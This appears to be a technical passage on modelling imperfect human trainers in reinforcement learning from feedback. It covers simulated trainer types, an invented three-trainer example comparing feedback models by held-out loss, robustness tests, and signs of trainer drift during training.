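On most of the Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human feedback worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same amount of simulated feedback. In Qbert, agents trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge. But in the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, people did better than the simulated trainer.

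### Five kinds of imperfect trainer

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a widely used set of simulated trainers who compare two clips. A perfect trainer adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the higher total. Each of the five imperfect types changes one thing:

- The stochastic type chooses partly at random. If the totals differ by D, it picks the better clip with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), where β is 1. That is 52% for a difference of 0.1 and 95% for a difference of 3.
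- The myopic type gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.
- The mistake type reverses its answer 10% of the time.
- The skip type gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum total.
- The equal type answers "equal" if the two totals are close enough.

Lee and colleagues found that two learning programs often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake types, which give wrong answers. In a hard task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal types were more useful than the perfect trainer. The researchers acknowledge that a single type may not match a real person, but a designer can combine several.

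*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five types to feedback on one clip at a time. Its simulated user gives each clip a score S from 0 to 1, based on qualities such as stability and speed, and labels it "good" if the score is above 0.5. The program then applies one of the five types, chosen at random, to each label. The next table shows the settings for the milder of two noise levels and which of the three departures from ideal feedback each type can produce.

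| Type | Change to the label | Praise for a suboptimal action | Scolding for the best action | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | "Good" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − 0.5))) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Myopic | Later steps count more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistake | Reversed 10% of the time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skip | Missing 10% of the time | No | No | Yes, at random |
| Equal | Set to 0.5 if S is within 0.1 of the threshold | No | No | No |

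The skip type changed the most between B-Pref and Kim and colleagues' version. In B-Pref, whether the trainer skips depends on how good the two clips are. Kim and colleagues have only one clip per label, and they delete labels at random. Randomly missing labels are less misleading than labels missing because the trainer was confused. A designer could imitate a confused trainer better by deleting the labels of clips that score close to 0.5.

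The stochastic type is also much noisier here than its name suggests. Because scores run only from 0 to 1, even a perfect clip has just a 62% chance of being labelled "good", and the worst possible clip has a 38% chance. In B-Pref the errors occur mainly when the choice is close, but here they occur almost everywhere. Across all five types, the milder setting alters 16% of the labels, and the stochastic type probably accounts for at least half of these.

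None of the five types makes a trainer praise a suboptimal action because it happened to turn out well. A B-Pref trainer can still do this when the task involves chance, because it adds up the reward the agent actually received. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win 9 or lose 10. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so the safe action is best. But a trainer who compares totals will prefer a winning gamble to the safe action, even if that trainer never makes a mistake. This doesn't happen in B-Pref's own tasks, which are physics simulations where the same action in the same state has the same result. To study praise for lucky outcomes, a designer needs a task with chance in it, such as the dog and the rat.

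### A test with real trainers

A designer can test a feedback model in four steps:

1. Collect feedback on a task whose best action the experimenter knows but the trainer finds unclear.
2. Count the positive, negative and silent responses by the quality of the action and the difficulty of the state.
3. Fit rival models to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest.
4. Train agents with simulated trainers who break the chosen model's assumptions.

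The human experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* is a good template for collecting and comparing the data. People judged pairs of short routes driven by a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points with each move, adjusted for coins and roadblocks. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van themselves, and the researchers removed those who did badly on a quiz. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

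Participants could also answer "can't tell", but the researchers discarded these answers. A test of a feedback model should keep them because they show which states confuse people.

To test a model of button-press feedback, the experimenter should have the agent follow a fixed schedule of actions instead of learning. Every action then gets enough responses, and the trainer's standards are less likely to change. The experimenter should also decide in advance which states are hard, for example those where the best action is only slightly better than the second best. Classifying states by how often the trainer gave no feedback would assume the result being tested.

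Experimenters can compare models by their average loss on held-out responses, using the same loss as CANDERE-COACH's filter. In the delivery task, the loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for a model in which people compare the rewards in the two clips, and 0.57 for a model in which they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. The last model also led to better driving. If a model is meant for new trainers, the held-out responses should come from people who did not supply its training data, because it may otherwise have learned only the habits of particular participants.

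Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give some theoretical support for judging models by this loss. They studied programs that infer a reward function from demonstrations, and proved that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the model's average loss minus the lowest average loss any model could achieve, so a model that predicts better has a smaller upper bound on its error. The constant c measures how strongly the evidence favours a single reward function.

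The guarantee fails if the evidence does not have a single clear peak. Hong and colleagues also proved that an almost perfect model can then lead to a badly wrong reward. Their example is contrived, because the person departs from the model at exactly the actions the program observes. Both results concern demonstrations, so they are only a guide for button presses.

### Three trainers with the same error rate

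The counts in this example are invented. Three trainers each respond to 1,200 actions, with 200 in every row of the table. A near miss is one step from the best action, and a far miss is two. Each entry gives the number of positive, negative and silent responses, in that order.

| State | Action | Trainer A | Trainer B | Trainer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best | 120 / 15 / 65 | 120 / 15 / 65 | 160 / 20 / 20 |
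| Easy | Near miss | 30 / 60 / 110 | 55 / 48 / 97 | 40 / 80 / 80 |
| Easy | Far miss | 30 / 60 / 110 | 5 / 72 / 123 | 40 / 80 / 80 |
| Hard | Best | 120 / 15 / 65 | 120 / 15 / 65 | 80 / 10 / 110 |
| Hard | Near miss | 30 / 60 / 110 | 55 / 48 / 97 | 20 / 40 / 140 |
| Hard | Far miss | 30 / 60 / 110 | 5 / 72 / 123 | 20 / 40 / 140 |

All three trainers gave the same total feedback. The best action received 240 rewards, 30 punishments and no response 130 times, while the other actions received 120 rewards, 240 punishments and no response 440 times. SABL's formula fits these totals exactly, with an error rate of 20%, μ+ = 0.25 and μ− = 0.625. An experimenter who looked only at the totals would choose a constant error rate for all three trainers, but it describes only Trainer A, who treats near and far misses alike and responds the same way in easy and hard states.

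Trainer B praises near misses 11 times as often as far ones, and difficulty makes no difference. This pattern favours a distance-based model. The formula from He et al. reproduces every count to within one response with μ+ = 0.6, μ− = 0.375, σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.2.

Trainer C treats near and far misses alike, but presses each button half as often in hard states. This supports a model in which some states confuse the trainer, who can't judge half of the actions in those states and gives no feedback on those actions.

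The next table gives each model's average loss on a second batch of responses, assuming the rates stay the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, the distance-based model uses separate response rates for each distance instead of a bell curve. A model that gave each of the three responses equal probability would have a loss of 1.10.

| Model | Trainer A | Trainer B | Trainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
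| Distance-based | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.938 |
| Confusing states | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.866 |

For Trainer A, the experimenter should choose the constant error rate because it is the simplest of the three models. With real data, the other models would usually predict new responses slightly worse because their extra parameters would partly fit chance patterns.

The gap of 0.047 for Trainer B applies to every response, so if the responses are independent, the distance-based model makes the whole record of 1,200 responses more than 10²⁴ times as probable.

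The choice of model changes what the agent learns. Trainer B is 2.2 times as likely to praise the best action as a near miss, and 24 times as likely to praise it as a far miss, but a model with a constant error rate puts both ratios at four. Trainer C is 0.25 times as likely to stay silent after the best action as after another in easy states, and 0.79 times as likely in hard ones. The constant model uses 0.59 for both, so the agent would learn too little from silence in easy states and too much in hard ones.

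The table can't show whether Trainer B is lenient or responding to luck, but the experimenter can find out by splitting each row by outcome. If 100 of the 110 positive responses to near misses followed a lucky success, the model should take the outcome into account. The experimenter should also check whether people praise a near miss more often than the best action, because none of the three models can correct for that.

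### Breaking the model's assumptions

A model that predicts one group of trainers well may fail with the next trainer. The experimenter can build a simulated trainer from the measured rates, change it in ways the model does not allow, and measure how much the agent's performance drops. To test a constant error rate, the experimenter could concentrate the simulated trainer's errors on one near miss. For a distance-based model, the simulated trainer could favour two settings at opposite ends of the scale. For a model with confusing states, it could give no feedback in states the experimenter had classed as easy.

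Every model should also be tested with a trainer who praises a suboptimal action more often than the best one. The robustness test of ABLUF by He and colleagues excluded this case. If the environment supplies a reward, it is also useful to compare the model with an agent that ignores the trainer, because this shows whether bad feedback is worse than none.

Testing a feedback model on one task is not enough. Li and colleagues tried errors chosen to get past the filter in RIME. With 40% of answers wrong, the simulated running robot scored 26, compared with 309 when the errors were random. But the walking robot scored higher with the chosen errors than with random ones at all four error rates they tried, for example 550 compared with 363 when 30% of answers were wrong. Someone who tested only the walking robot would have concluded that the filter could handle its worst case.

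### Warning signs during training

Some failures show up only after training has started, and a common one is silence that clusters in particular states. Suppose the model predicts silence on 30% of visits, but the trainer is silent on 13 of 20 visits to one state. If the model were right, the chance of at least that many silences would be about 0.1%. In a task with hundreds of states, one such cluster may be a coincidence, but several suggest that the trainer can't judge what happens in those states. The program should then stop learning from silence there, and the designer could add a "can't tell" button.

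Repeated errors on the same action are another sign that the trainer's errors are not independent. If they were independent and occurred 10% of the time, a trainer who had mislabelled an action once would mislabel it again only 10% of the time. If the repeat rate is nearer 50%, many of the errors are misjudgements rather than slips, and the model should give repeated labels much less weight. The designer can measure this rate only on actions whose correct label is known, so it helps to include a few of them in the session.

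Estimates of the trainer's habits may also drift. If a trainer praises 60 of the first 100 correct actions and 45 of the next 100, the chance of a difference at least that large is about 3% if the trainer's habits haven't changed. Some drift is normal, and Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, expect people to adjust their standards. Their program therefore makes fine distinctions between poor attempts early on and later merges them into a single "low quality" category.

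To find the cause of the drift, the designer can replay some clips from the start of the session to the trainer. If the trainer now judges them differently, their standards have changed and old feedback should count for less. If the judgements are the same, the agent's behaviour has probably changed instead, and the model's old response rates don't fit the agent's new actions.
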